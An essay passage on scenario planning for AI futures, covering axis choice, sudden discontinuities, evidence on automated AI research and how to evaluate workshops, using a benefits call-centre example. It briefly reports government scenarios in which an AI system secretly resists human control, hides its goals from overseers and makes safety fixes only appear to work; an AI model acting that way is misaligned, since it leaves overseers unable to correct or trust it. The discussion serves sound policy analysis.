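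But the level of technology changes from one story to the next. In Democratizing AI, better interfaces have joined human and machine abilities, and Alex Rutherford, a research foundation director who appears in all four scenarios, starts her day by putting in an AI contact lens. In Technocratic AI, most of the advances are in consumer products and research changes relatively little. In Autonomous AI, knowledge advances well beyond what people could achieve on their own. ARL/CNI say they wanted the set to range from AI applications that fail to AI that surpasses people.

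As a result, the reader can't tell whether research flourishes in Democratizing AI because society designs AI carefully or because the technology is remarkable. A library that reads the story and invests in careful design might be disappointed if the technology never arrives.

The adaptation axis has a separate flaw, because it combines how much AI people adopt with how well they adjust to it. In Divisive AI, people adopt AI hastily and adjust to it badly, so the scenario belongs at the high end for adoption and the low end for adjustment. In a later toolkit, ARL/CNI renamed this scenario Laissez-faire AI but kept the axis. They could have made adoption and adjustment the two axes, since fast adoption with poor adjustment is a believable and unpleasant future.

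A team that leaves capability off its axes should write down what AI can do in all four scenarios before anybody starts drafting them. That keeps the comparison fair, but the team then has the health department's problem, because the whole set depends on one guess about capability. It could write the set twice, at two levels of capability, but few managers will read eight scenarios. A quicker check is to take the option that looks best at the end and ask whether it would still look best if AI were much weaker, and if it were much stronger.

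### Does capability decide the rest?

All of these remedies assume that capability drives the other forces. The case for this is strongest if AI takes over AI research, because each generation of systems would then help build the next one sooner. Capability would soon grow much faster than even the quickest institutions could change their laws, budgets or training schemes. METR found that AI doing AI research accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that this process has already started.

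Slow organisations might also be less of an obstacle to very capable AI. In Transformation Economy, start-ups built around AI disrupt slower companies, and others respond by accepting legal risks that they would once have avoided. In Take-Off, AI systems join companies as "drop-in remote workers". A company often has to reorganise its work before it benefits much from ordinary software, but a system that can immediately take over an employee's inbox requires less reorganisation.

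Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take the opposing view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, although they don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. But they argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. If they are right, a workshop that puts capability on its main axis and treats adoption as a consequence has its priorities backwards.

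GO-Science cites two findings about obstacles to people accepting AI. Liu, Wang and Vincent (2020) found that people considered self-driving vehicles acceptable only if they were significantly safer than human drivers, an obstacle that more capable AI can eventually overcome. Föyen and colleagues (2025) found that 90% of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even if they rated the AI's advice as better. More capable AI won't overcome that obstacle by giving better advice.

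But there is also evidence that individuals, and some people in finance, hand tasks over to AI quickly when nothing stops them. After passing 100 million users, ChatGPT grew more than four times as fast as mobile phone subscriptions had from the same point. The AI Security Institute studied more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to outside tools, and found that new ones for finance increasingly let AI act on its own, for example by transferring assets, instead of only reading data.

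GO-Science seems to treat capability as the deciding factor in its stories, but not in the assumptions behind them. For the high-adoption scenarios, it lists conditions that "would also need to be true". Regulation and public backlash must not prevent adoption, companies must have strong incentives, and organisations and their employees must change their behaviour as much as AI requires. GO-Science calls these assumptions highly uncertain. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the change in behaviour to be slow. That change is important and uncertain enough to count as a critical uncertainty, and it would make a better second axis than labour displacement, which largely follows from it.

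Each side may be right about some cases, depending largely on whether people can bypass a slow organisation. Customers can leave a bank that is slow to use AI, and a hacker can use a new model to steal a hospital's records however slowly the hospital adopts AI itself. In such cases capability probably does determine how fast things change, and leaving it off the axes would be reckless. But somebody who is waiting for a benefit payment can't take the claim to another ministry. In much of government, rules and habits may limit what AI does for many years after it could have done more, so a department's scenarios should vary those as much as they vary the technology.

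Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This suggests a better version of the health department's remedy, in which a workshop treats AI's lead over experts on verifiable tasks as a predetermined element, since it appears even in GO-Science's slow scenarios, and puts only open-ended tasks on the capability axis. The workshop could then avoid arguing about a nearly settled question while keeping the slow future in the test.

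For the call-centre official, the capability axis then becomes whether AI can cope with a caller who rings about a late payment and turns out to be facing eviction. Her other axis is whether the law and the public let software settle a claim.

| | Only a person may settle a claim | Software may settle a claim |
|---|---|---|
| **AI copes with routine enquiries only** | Staff do most of the work and use AI to look things up, so the cheap ten-year contract would have been fine | Software settles simple claims in seconds and mishandles difficult ones, so fewer people ring but their problems are worse |
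| **AI copes with nearly any enquiry** | AI drafts every decision, and staff approve most of them without reading them properly | Few people work on the phones, and she ends the contract early |

These axes aren't fully independent, since better AI makes permission more likely. Suppose her colleagues think the two levels of AI are equally likely, and put the chance of permission at 70% if AI copes with nearly everything and 40% if it doesn't. The correlation is then about 0.3, and even the least likely corner has a probability of 15%. All four stories are worth writing, and the contract would have to meet different needs in each. In the bottom left corner, for example, she needs fewer people, but they have to be confident enough to overrule a machine that is nearly always right.

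Her plan for ending the contract also needs correcting. When a system passes the quarterly test, she learns which row of the matrix she is in but not which column. She should give notice only when a system has passed and the department has legal permission to act on its answers.

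## Can a workshop anticipate a sudden break in AI development?

In all four call-centre stories, the official has time to react. AI improves from one quarterly test to the next, a system passes, and she gives notice on the contract. The plan fails if AI goes from handling routine enquiries to handling nearly everything between two tests, or if the supplier suddenly withdraws its systems. Either event could be a discontinuity, a break after which past trends no longer help predict what comes next. *Global Discontinuity* (2023), a paper about scenarios for the environment and society, reserves the word for lasting changes in how a system works. A week-long software failure at the call centre doesn't count if everything then goes back to normal.

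### Named, unnamed and hidden discontinuities

People can sometimes name a sudden break before it happens. For AI, the obvious candidate is the automation of AI research, which the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) calls the explicit aim of the leading developers. One participant who follows the news is enough to raise this possibility in a workshop.

Nobody in the room will have thought of some other discontinuities. A mild example is the change in how developers improve their models. Until mid-2024, according to GO-Science, progress came mainly from using more data and computing power in the first phase of training. Since then, the largest gains have come from later phases, in which models learn to work through a problem before they answer. Few outsiders at a workshop in 2023 could have identified this possibility.

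A hidden discontinuity forms when several gradual trends, each visible to everyone, add up to something new without anyone noticing. The 1973 oil crisis was partly an example, because slow changes in demand and reserves had removed the slack from the system before the embargo.

A sudden break could easily occur in a call centre. Suppose the centre starts with 100 staff and cuts them in proportion as AI takes over calls, and that each person can take 20% more calls than usual in an emergency. When AI handles 10% of calls, the remaining 90 people can cover for a complete software failure, and staff can just about do so until AI's share reaches 17%. At 50%, they can answer only 60% of the calls. Passing 17% has no immediate effect, and the AI may work perfectly for years afterwards, but from then on a complete software failure would leave some calls unanswered.

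GO-Science includes changes like this in its scenarios. In Augmented Growth, many workers depend entirely on AI and struggle when it fails. In Transformation Economy, people overrule AI less and less, and gradually lose influence over decisions. Workshop participants can look for more changes of this kind by taking three trends from different clusters and asking what stops working if all of them continue.

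### Why scenario planners prefer gradual change

Scenario planners have long known about this problem. Van Notten and colleagues, quoted in *Global Discontinuity*, examined how scenario studies dealt with discontinuity and wrote that the idea has a "generally negative connotation" for people who develop scenarios. After the 2008 financial crisis, many scenario analysts concluded that short-lived events would not much affect long-term patterns.

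*Global Discontinuity* gives four reasons why mainstream scenarios favour gradual change. Many planners believe that the world evolves in small steps, or that surprises average out in the long run. Scientists are reluctant to speculate. Governments take part in many of the exercises, and cautious officials from different countries have to agree on the result. Mathematical models use equations fitted to the past, which makes gradual change much easier to calculate. The set of emissions scenarios that the UN's climate panel used in the early 2000s explicitly left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios, and the need for consensus ruled out imaginative titles for the scenarios it did include.

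This list is based on the researchers' experience of global environmental studies. They admit that they paid little attention to business and military scenarios, where planners may consider surprises more often. Some of the list applies poorly to AI workshops. Intuitive logics needs no equations, and the British government was not too cautious to publish a scenario in which an AI system secretly resists human control. The reluctance to speculate does apply, because participants have to agree that each story is plausible.

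The way participants write the stories adds to the problem. In stage 8, each event needs a cause, and participants trace these causes back to forces they can already see. This excludes a discontinuity without a visible cause. For example, a participant who feels that AI will change suddenly in 2028 can't add that change to the story if the only cause they can give is "something we haven't thought of".

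Derbyshire and Wright argue that the method relies too heavily on events that cause later ones. They draw on Aristotle, who also asked what a thing is made of, what form it has and what purpose it serves. Purpose is particularly useful for AI, because people can see that very rich companies are trying to automate AI research without knowing which technical advance would achieve it. Workshop participants can start with that aim, ask what would have to be true for the companies to succeed, and write the story backwards. This helps with discontinuities that people can already name, but less with others, because participants have to describe an aim before they can work back from it.

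### Replacing "plausible" with "surprising"

A simpler change is to stage 4, in which participants describe two extreme but plausible outcomes for each cluster. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues propose asking for surprising outcomes instead. They reason that people judge plausibility by what has happened before, whereas a surprise by definition conflicts with their experience.

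The procedure stays the same until the group has sorted its driving forces into clusters. For each cluster, the participants then:

1. study a diagram of how the forces affect one another, without assuming a direction of change;
2. note the current value of the outcome, such as today's median house price;
3. look at one version of the diagram that leads to a high outcome and another that leads to a low one;
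4. name a surprising high value and a surprising low value for the target year.

The group then ranks the clusters and builds its matrix as usual, but with ends that are further apart.

The researchers tested the wording on 264 university graduates recruited online. Each person worked alone for about 20 minutes on two subjects, monthly deaths from Covid-19 in England and the median British house price. The starting values, from August 2021, were 2,989 deaths and £264,244. Participants gave a high and a low value for a date some months later. The researchers asked a third of them for surprising values, a third for plausible ones and a third for probable ones. Each person saw one simple diagram and one with more forces and links. The table shows the average distance between the high and low values.

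| Wording | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | 39,935 | 10,120 | £174,000 | £213,000 |
| Plausible | 4,032 | 10,739 | £100,000 | £83,000 |
| Probable | 5,123 | 5,172 | £66,000 | £85,000 |

Asking for surprising values rather than plausible ones clearly widened the range for house prices, roughly doubling it. The result for deaths is much weaker, although the overall difference was statistically significant. With the complex diagram, "surprising" produced a slightly narrower range than "plausible". With the simple diagram, a few enormous answers probably account for much of the difference, because the standard deviation was three times the average.

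The comparison between "plausible" and "probable" may matter more. Intuitive logics avoids probabilities partly because its users believe that thinking about plausibility stretches the imagination further. Derbyshire and colleagues found no significant difference between the two words for deaths and only a small one for house prices. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants in the "surprising" group treated the plausible and the probable as much the same. If workshop participants do the same, a group can never mention probability and still produce four fairly probable scenarios.

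The trial has obvious limits. The participants were not experts, did not draw their own diagrams and had no colleagues to talk them out of an extreme answer. A real exercise can also last several days. The researchers measured how wide the ranges were but not how useful they were, and a range of house prices can be wide enough to avoid surprises yet too wide to be useful.

Still, a facilitator can easily ask for "surprising" values instead of "plausible" ones, and can require a reason for every extreme value. Suppose an AI system now does at least as well as the call-centre staff on 30% of the official's test enquiries. Her colleagues might call 20% and 70% plausible for 2030. Asked for surprising values, one might say 99%, because AI has automated its own research, and another might say zero, because the American government has restricted foreign access to the best systems and the department's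 supplier has left the market. GO-Science lists continued British access among the conditions for its high-adoption scenarios, but a group looking only for plausible values might never think of losing it.

The new wording only extends an axis the group already has, so the scenarios still leave out any discontinuity involving something nobody wrote on a sticky note.

### How AI exercises have dealt with it

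GO-Science's Take-Off scenario describes a specific discontinuity, in which automated AI research sets off rapid improvements. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all mental work. The American government and the leading companies form a partnership that controls access. Britain and other close allies get limited access some months later, and the public gets it some months after that.

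The scenario describes the world after the break in detail but spends only a sentence or two on the break itself. A reader learns that progress accelerated, but not what people noticed in 2027 or 2028 or how long they had to act, which is what a department would most want to know. The delay in access also matters more in this scenario. A six-month lag behind the best systems means a threefold difference in task time horizon at METR's recent rate, but a tenfold difference if the doubling time fell to 1.8 months.

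Parts of the world in Take-Off are also surprisingly familiar. AI compresses decades of scientific breakthroughs into years, yet economic growth only reaches the level of the boom after the Second World War. One defence is that these AI systems have existed for at most two years by the end of 2030, and GO-Science expects that growth could become unprecedented in the following decade. But this may also be an example of people using a number from the past to make a strange future seem plausible.

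The Centre for Future Generations listed discontinuous take-off as a parameter but left it out of its nine core parameters. It kept the speed-up of AI research as a core parameter, so its scenarios cover a likely cause of a sudden break but do not treat suddenness as a separate uncertainty.

GO-Science also recommends an exercise in which a department takes its plans and the scenarios and adds a shock. Participants ask whether the shock would make some scenarios more likely, how it would change conditions in their field, and what preparations would help. The guidance distinguishes three types:

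| Type of shock | GO-Science's example |
|---|---|
| A policy that people expect to work fails | Checks agreed between governments and AI companies fail, because nobody can test a general system in every use |
| A trend that people expect to continue stops | The big technology companies fall behind and do not catch up |
| Something happens that people do not expect | The whole world supports common safety standards |

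The examples are not very surprising, because the scenarios already contain something close to each. In Take-Off, the AI conceals its goals and the fixes only appear to work. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete with the leaders, and in Augmented Growth, allied countries share safety standards. A department that used only these examples would mostly consider futures it had already read about.

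The first two types are nevertheless a good way to approach unnamed discontinuities. They begin with something the organisation expects and remove it, so nobody has to guess the cause. The official's colleagues can easily write down "we expect the system to be available on Monday" and cross it out, even though they cannot list every event that might deprive them of their AI system. Asking participants directly for unexpected events is harder, because they have to name something they have not thought of.

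### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The evidence from late 2026 supports neither leaving automated AI research out of a workshop as far-fetched nor treating it as certain and putting it into every scenario as a predetermined element.

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, published that month, reported that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

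At Anthropic, by contrast, progress had roughly doubled in speed, and Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. GO-Science assumes the opposite in its middle scenarios, where AI automates much of AI research but shortages of computing power and data reduce the benefit. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about what it all meant.

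Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation to be a plausible explanation. In its stock market flotation filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Both readings are defensible because the threshold falls well within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times.

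On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he also linked it to faster launches.

The two statements may both be true, even though the second sounds like a reversal after less than two months. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI can do a lot of the work while progress continues at the same rate. The situation may also have changed since October. A company also has some reason to sound calm in a safety report and impressive in an interview, so neither statement is strong evidence.

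The main question is whether each advance shortens the wait for the next one. Even an exact figure for today's acceleration would not answer this, because a single doubling of speed is not a runaway process. The table shows how long a series of doublings of the task time horizon would take if the next one takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time, the same time or 10% more time than the one before.

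| Each doubling takes | 3 doublings (8-fold) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about 1,000,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 9.8 months | 23 months | 32 months |
| The same time | 10.8 months | 36 months | 6 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 11.9 months | 57 months | 17 years |

In the first row, the total would never exceed 36 months, however many doublings there were. But a shortage of chips or electricity would break this pattern at some point, and a measure based on software tasks would stop meaning much long before a millionfold increase. Planners still can't wait to see which world they are in, because after three doublings (the first column) the worlds differ by only about a month on either side, which would be hard to detect in METR's data. By the time the difference is obvious, a department in the first row's world will have lost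 most of the time it had to prepare.

A workshop should therefore treat automated AI research as a critical uncertainty and ask whether progress keeps accelerating. It needs at least one scenario in which progress keeps accelerating, and one in which AI helps a great deal with research but progress stays roughly steady, as Google described in October.

### Are scenarios better at this than trend forecasts?

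People usually defend scenarios by arguing that forecasters cannot predict the end of a trend by extending it. GO-Science makes a version of this argument, writing that scenarios help people "think beyond linear forecasts".

But forecasts of AI are seldom linear. A trend that doubles every few months soon reaches levels most people find absurd, and participants who have to agree on what is plausible will tend to settle on something more moderate. The 2023 team set the low end of its capability axis too low by allowing for a slowdown that did not come. Extending the trend would have avoided that mistake. In November 2026, Cotra noted that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human experts, within a year. That is a more sudden future than the government's scenario team imagined, since Take-Off doesn't begin until 2029.

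The defence is stronger for sudden slowdowns. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts the supply of chips and progress slows after 2028. A curve fitted to past progress would not account for such a conflict. In its look ahead from Slow Burn to 2040, GO-Science also warns that a slowdown could leave institutions more exposed to a later breakthrough, because they might have stopped expecting one. A forecaster could work that out too, but only by telling a story about how events might unfold rather than extending the trend.

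Scenarios also cover what happens after a break. A forecaster's curve may show when AI is likely to pass a certain level, but not what a ministry will do the following week. Scenarios have this advantage even if the forecaster predicts the date better, but only if the workshop includes a break among its scenarios. The evidence on the word "plausible" gives some reason to doubt that it will.

### Planning when the premises no longer hold

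Take-Off is hard to use even for a department that takes it seriously. The official is supposed to mark her contract with a tick or a cross. But in this scenario an AI system controls critical infrastructure and hides its goals from the people in charge, so the price of answering telephones hardly matters. The contract depends on there being a functioning government to sign it and somebody who can still tell the software what to do.

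The scenario is more useful to ministers. GO-Science deliberately leaves new British policies out of its scenarios, so Take-Off describes what might happen if the government took no new action. Ministers can work backwards from it to identify the decisions they would have to make before 2029. For example, they might want rules on which critical systems AI may control, because these would be much harder to introduce once an arms race had started and the AI was already in place.

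To its credit, the Department of Health and Social Care did use Take-Off, and it extended all three of its chosen scenarios further into the future to test the health system under "more extreme but still plausible conditions". But that wording is almost the same as the instruction that Derbyshire and colleagues found inadequate. A second round that replaced "plausible" with "surprising" would be easy to add.

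An official without a minister's powers can identify the assumptions her plan depends on and work out what it would take to manage without each one. She doesn't need to know why the AI has become unavailable or untrustworthy. Suppose 30% of callers cannot safely wait, because they face eviction or have no money for food. If each staff member can take 20% more calls than usual in an emergency, she needs at least 25 of the original 100 staff to answer those callers without AI. They also need regular practice and records they can read without the AI.

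This gives her a minimum number of staff for every scenario in her matrix, including the one in which software settles most claims and hardly anybody works on the phones. Keeping twenty-five people in case the software fails is expensive if it never does. She can recover part of the cost by giving them the difficult claims, which would also keep them in practice.

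## If scenarios are not predictions, what would count as failure?

The official keeps 25 people on her staff in case of a failure that may never happen. Scenario planners would call her exercise a success even if all its stories turned out wrong, because it changed how she thinks about the contract. This is their main reply to the objections about AI. It is a serious one, but it rules out the obvious way to judge an exercise, which is to wait and see what happens.

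### Scenarios as a way of changing minds

Six scenario researchers set out the defence in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a special issue of the *California Management Review*. One of them, Rafael Ramírez of Oxford, also co-wrote the account of the fast method that Fazer and Unum used. The six accept that people can predict some elements of the future but not the whole. They value scenarios for exposing managers' assumptions and updating their mental models, the simplified pictures of the world that people use to make decisions. Wack had wanted the same at Shell. He said decision makers had to "reorganize their mental model of reality" (quoted in *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures*, 2008).

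On this view, a scenario can be useful long before the year it describes. Suppose a security manager in 2023 reads a scenario in which AI writes most of a company's software by 2030, and asks which of his checks depend on a person having written the code. If AI reaches that point in 2026, the scenario is no longer useful as a description of 2030, but he has had three years to fix the checks.

The second part of the defence is that the speed of AI development is a reason to use scenarios. A forecaster who extends a trend needs the future to resemble the past, and an accountant who values an investment usually needs one agreed projection of its earnings. Both methods are hard to use when conditions keep changing, which is when Chermack and colleagues write that the value of scenario planning is most evident. The official can't simply calculate which contract to choose, because she doesn't know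 when AI will be able to handle her callers.

Their most interesting example is NASA's Johnson Space Center, which González and Heracleous studied for the special issue. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy. NASA's planners picked a team of unconventional thinkers from outside the leadership, who wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre became an "integrator" that linked NASA with private companies and foreign partners. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006, they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which fitted what the centre had always done. But people kept talking about the integrator idea, and the centre later formed alliances with industry and created the post of chief technologist. Since 2020 SpaceX, a private company, has flown NASA's astronauts to the space station.

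Anybody who had assessed the exercise straight after the retreat would have called it a waste of time, so the case supports the idea that scenarios can work slowly. But it is hard to know how much the scenarios contributed, because NASA began paying companies to develop cargo spacecraft in 2006, which might have pushed the centre towards partnerships anyway. One of the two researchers had also spent more than three decades inside NASA, which helps in describing the case in detail but not in judging it as an outsider would.

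### A defence that is hard to lose with

Shell's scenarios count as a success because the oil shock came, and NASA's count as one even though its leaders rejected them. A scenario that AI overtakes can also count as a success, because it may already have changed somebody's thinking. The Government Office for Science adds that the real future will "include elements from each scenario", which would be true of almost any future. If no outcome can count as a failure, outcomes can't show that the method works better than an ordinary away-day.

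Chermack and colleagues accept part of this. They write that the quality of scenarios varies widely and that the field has no standard, objective criteria for judging it. In another study from the special issue, Wade and colleagues read the climate reports of 24 large Australian companies. Most gave little detail about how they built their scenarios or used them in strategy, and only some could point to concrete changes in investment or risk management. All 24 could say they had done scenario analysis, so having scenarios is not enough to count as success.

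A set of scenarios comes close to being a prediction, even though a single story isn't one, because the team that chooses the ends of an axis is saying which outcomes are plausible. GO-Science's 2023 team put the low end of its capability axis at a level that AI passed in less than three years. That was a mistake about AI, even if the team calls the scenarios exploratory. Claims about causes, such as the assumption that more capable AI leads to more adoption, can be mistaken in the same way. It is fair to check a team's range and reasoning, but not to blame the team because one story didn't come true.

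### Three things to measure

In their 2019 review, Wright and colleagues list six attributes that a method for tackling messy problems should have, and they reject anecdotes of success as evidence that a method works. Two of the attributes are close to tests. The method should support strategies that perform acceptably whatever happens, and it should end in agreed actions, each with a person responsible and a date for reporting back. A department could turn these two attributes into three measurements.

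| Question | What to measure | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Do participants revise their assumptions? | What each person assumes, in writing, before the workshop, just after it and six months later | They revise no more than people who did not attend, or they move away from the evidence |
| Do decisions change? | The option each person would choose, and why, before and after | The choices, the reasons and the plans for changing course all stay the same |
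| Do the decisions hold up? | How the old and new choices perform in futures that somebody else wrote | The new choice does no better than the old one |

The direction of a revision matters as much as its size. The official could ask her colleagues, before and after the workshop, what share of enquiries an AI system can already answer as well as staff do, and compare their guesses with the correct figure from her quarterly test. If that figure is 30% and the average guess goes from 25% to 60%, the workshop has changed her colleagues' minds but made their estimates less accurate.

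A workshop can succeed without changing a decision. A participant might keep the contract she had already chosen and add a rule for ending it. The second test therefore covers reasons and plans as well as the choice itself.

The third test uses regret to measure how badly a choice can go. A contract's regret is how much more it costs than the better of the two contracts in the same future. Suppose the cheap contract costs £5 million a year for ten years, whatever happens. The flexible one costs £6 million a year until the department leaves it, after which software does the work for £1 million a year. The first two futures below come from her workshop, and an outsider wrote the third.

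| Future | Cost of cheap contract | Cost of flexible contract | Regret of cheap contract | Regret of flexible contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI never copes with the calls | £50m | £60m | £0 | £10m |
| AI takes over after three years | £50m | £25m | £25m | £0 |
| AI takes over after three years, but two years later a scandal forces the department to hire people again, at £8m a year | £50m | £60m | £0 | £10m |

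The flexible contract passes because its largest regret is £10 million, compared with £25 million for the cheap one. It would have failed if hiring people again had cost £12 million a year, because its regret in the third future would then have been £30 million. The outsider is important because people who test a decision only against the stories that led them to it will usually find that it passes.

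All three tests need a comparison group, which GO-Science could easily set up. Its foresight team offers to help departments apply the scenarios, so it could randomly choose which teams get a workshop first and compare them with the teams still waiting. A third group could spend the same day discussing an ordinary trend forecast. Without that group, nobody could tell whether the scenarios had helped or whether any day spent thinking about AI would have done as well.

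### What the experiments found

Tests of this kind are rare. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviews 52 pieces of research on scenarios and finds "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people often make about them. It identifies only one study that concretely assessed the effect on an organisation's performance. In the two British industries studied, water supply and IT consulting, companies that used scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital. But this may be because strong companies have more time and money for scenarios.

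Wright, Bradfield and Cairns reviewed intuitive logics more favorably in 2013, but they assessed what the method is designed to do rather than what it achieves.

One of the main promises of scenarios is that they cure overconfidence, but two early experiments contradicted each other on this. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had MBA students estimate figures such as a company's market share, and they gave wider ranges after using scenarios. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek had psychology undergraduates forecast figures such as Chicago's murder rate, and those who used scenarios were more confident than a control group.

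Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, review both experiments and then report a more realistic study, in which they ran three workshops at American transport agencies with experts the agencies had invited to help plan the next 30 years. A few days beforehand, the experts said which investments they would recommend and how sure they were. At the workshop, each expert read one of up to four ready-made scenarios, watched a video about it and discussed it in a group. They used poker chips to show which investments would be useful in that scenario and which would be wasteful. After lunch, the groups compared results. The experts answered the original questions again after the morning session and once more after the afternoon session.

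In the first two workshops, at a state transport department and a port, the experts changed 55% and 69% of their judgements by the end of the day. But their confidence stayed about the same overall, averaging 81.1% before and 81.4% after at the port.

The changes partly fitted the scenario. After the port's experts had worked with one scenario, 63% of their changed judgements about investments that suited it had become more favourable, and 69% of those about investments that would be wasteful in it had become less favourable. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the experts had just voted on which investments were useful. More than half of the changed judgements concerned investments that were neither clearly useful nor clearly wasteful, and these split almost evenly, 48% to 52%. People often give slightly different answers when they repeat a questionnaire, and without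 a control group there is no way to tell how much of the change was due to this.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, produced the most useful result. Twenty-seven experts chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure, from border crossings to ports. Before the workshop, they chose the least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, 65% of the time. Afterwards they chose it 50% of the time, and the combined share of the two most flexible strategies rose from 20% to 34%. Phadnis and colleagues call this statistically significant, but they treated the 351 answers as independent when they came from only 27 people. The experts had also just spent a day hearing about uncertainty, and the questionnaire identified which options were flexible. A flexible strategy is also not always the better choice, as the first row of the official's table shows.

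Two other experiments had comparison groups. One, Meissner and Wulf's *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated their own decisions.

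Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, came closest to the third test. They asked people to recommend a fishery management strategy using a decision tool that gave them either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group significantly more often chose strategies that performed well across the full range of uncertainties, mainly, it seems, because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

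This study is probably the best evidence for the practitioners' defence, because it compares scenarios with a real alternative and doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own choices. However, it tested a decision tool rather than a workshop. The researchers had to define the full range of uncertainties before they could say which strategies were robust. They could do that for a fishery, but the range of uncertainties for AI is disputed.

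### How a workshop can mislead

However, Megan Crawford, who also co-wrote the special issue's introduction, found that even a very small change in the information she gave volunteers could bias their thinking in several ways. In her doctoral research at the University of Strathclyde, *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases* (Crawford, 2021), she tested hundreds of volunteers on three stages of intuitive logics: collecting driving forces, working out how they affect one another, and judging their importance and predictability. The volunteers worked from short descriptions of organisations, such as a local zoo, in versions with a high or a low threat. She lists a lack of control conditions among the limitations, and she tested three separate stages rather than a whole workshop, though every workshop starts with some kind of briefing.

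An AI briefing might open with METR's chart of task time horizons, or with the finding that only one in four British businesses uses AI. Both are accurate, but participants will probably write different sticky notes depending on which they see. A facilitator could give each briefing to half the group and compare the notes before pooling them. If the two sets differ a lot, the difference reflects the briefing rather than anything about the future.

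Using several scenarios doesn't necessarily correct the problem. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, describes experiments in which people made forecasts after reading optimistic or pessimistic stories. The stories shifted readers' judgements and increased their confidence. Even reading a second story that pointed the other way made them more confident in their first forecast. Intuitive logics doesn't ask people to make forecasts, but a manager who leaves a workshop more certain than before has missed its point.

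Philip Tetlock found that scenario exercises can also distort experts' estimates of probability. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events for almost 20 years, typically asking how likely each of three outcomes was. Open-minded experts did best, but according to CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, they also risked giving alternatives probabilities that added up to more than one. Scenario exercises could cause this because splitting a possibility into detailed stories makes each one easier to imagine.

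Suppose one of the official's colleagues thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will handle nearly all calls by 2030, which leaves 70% for the alternative. The facilitator then asks her how likely each of three things is to bring this about first: a better model from the present supplier, a new company, or simpler benefit rules that make the questions easier. She answers 20%, 15% and 15%. These add up to 50%, although she has learned nothing new about AI. If she still gives the alternative 70%, her total is 120%.

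Leaving probabilities out of the method doesn't stop a detailed story from making its outcome seem more likely. People who decide how much to spend on a risk have some likelihood in mind, and leaving it unstated makes the error harder to find. With AI, the effect may sometimes help by accident, since most forecasts of capability have been too low, but a detailed story about a collapse in AI investment would inflate that possibility just as easily.

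Vividness is also a poor guide to whether a scenario has succeeded. *The As-If Machine* (2026) is an experiment on personalised AI stories that make distant policy risks feel close. Participants rated whether they could picture themselves in the scene, were mentally involved, wanted to know what came next and were emotionally affected. These are sensible measures of absorption, but a completely misleading story could get the highest score on all four.

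### AI exercises: plenty of use, little measurement

Organisations do use AI scenarios. British departments have tested policies against the GO-Science set. In spring 2025, a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, held a full-day exercise with the office that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Its *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a workshop in Washington in July 2026, where 46 leaders from AI companies, trade unions and other organisations compared two very different futures and worked backwards to find actions worth taking in 2026 in either case.

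These reports show that the exercises took place and that busy people thought them worth attending, but not that anybody made a better decision. *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* (Hermann, 2026) describes a workshop on the next ten years of AI that left participants hopeful. That isn't evidence of better decisions either, because hope may be useful but could also be misplaced.

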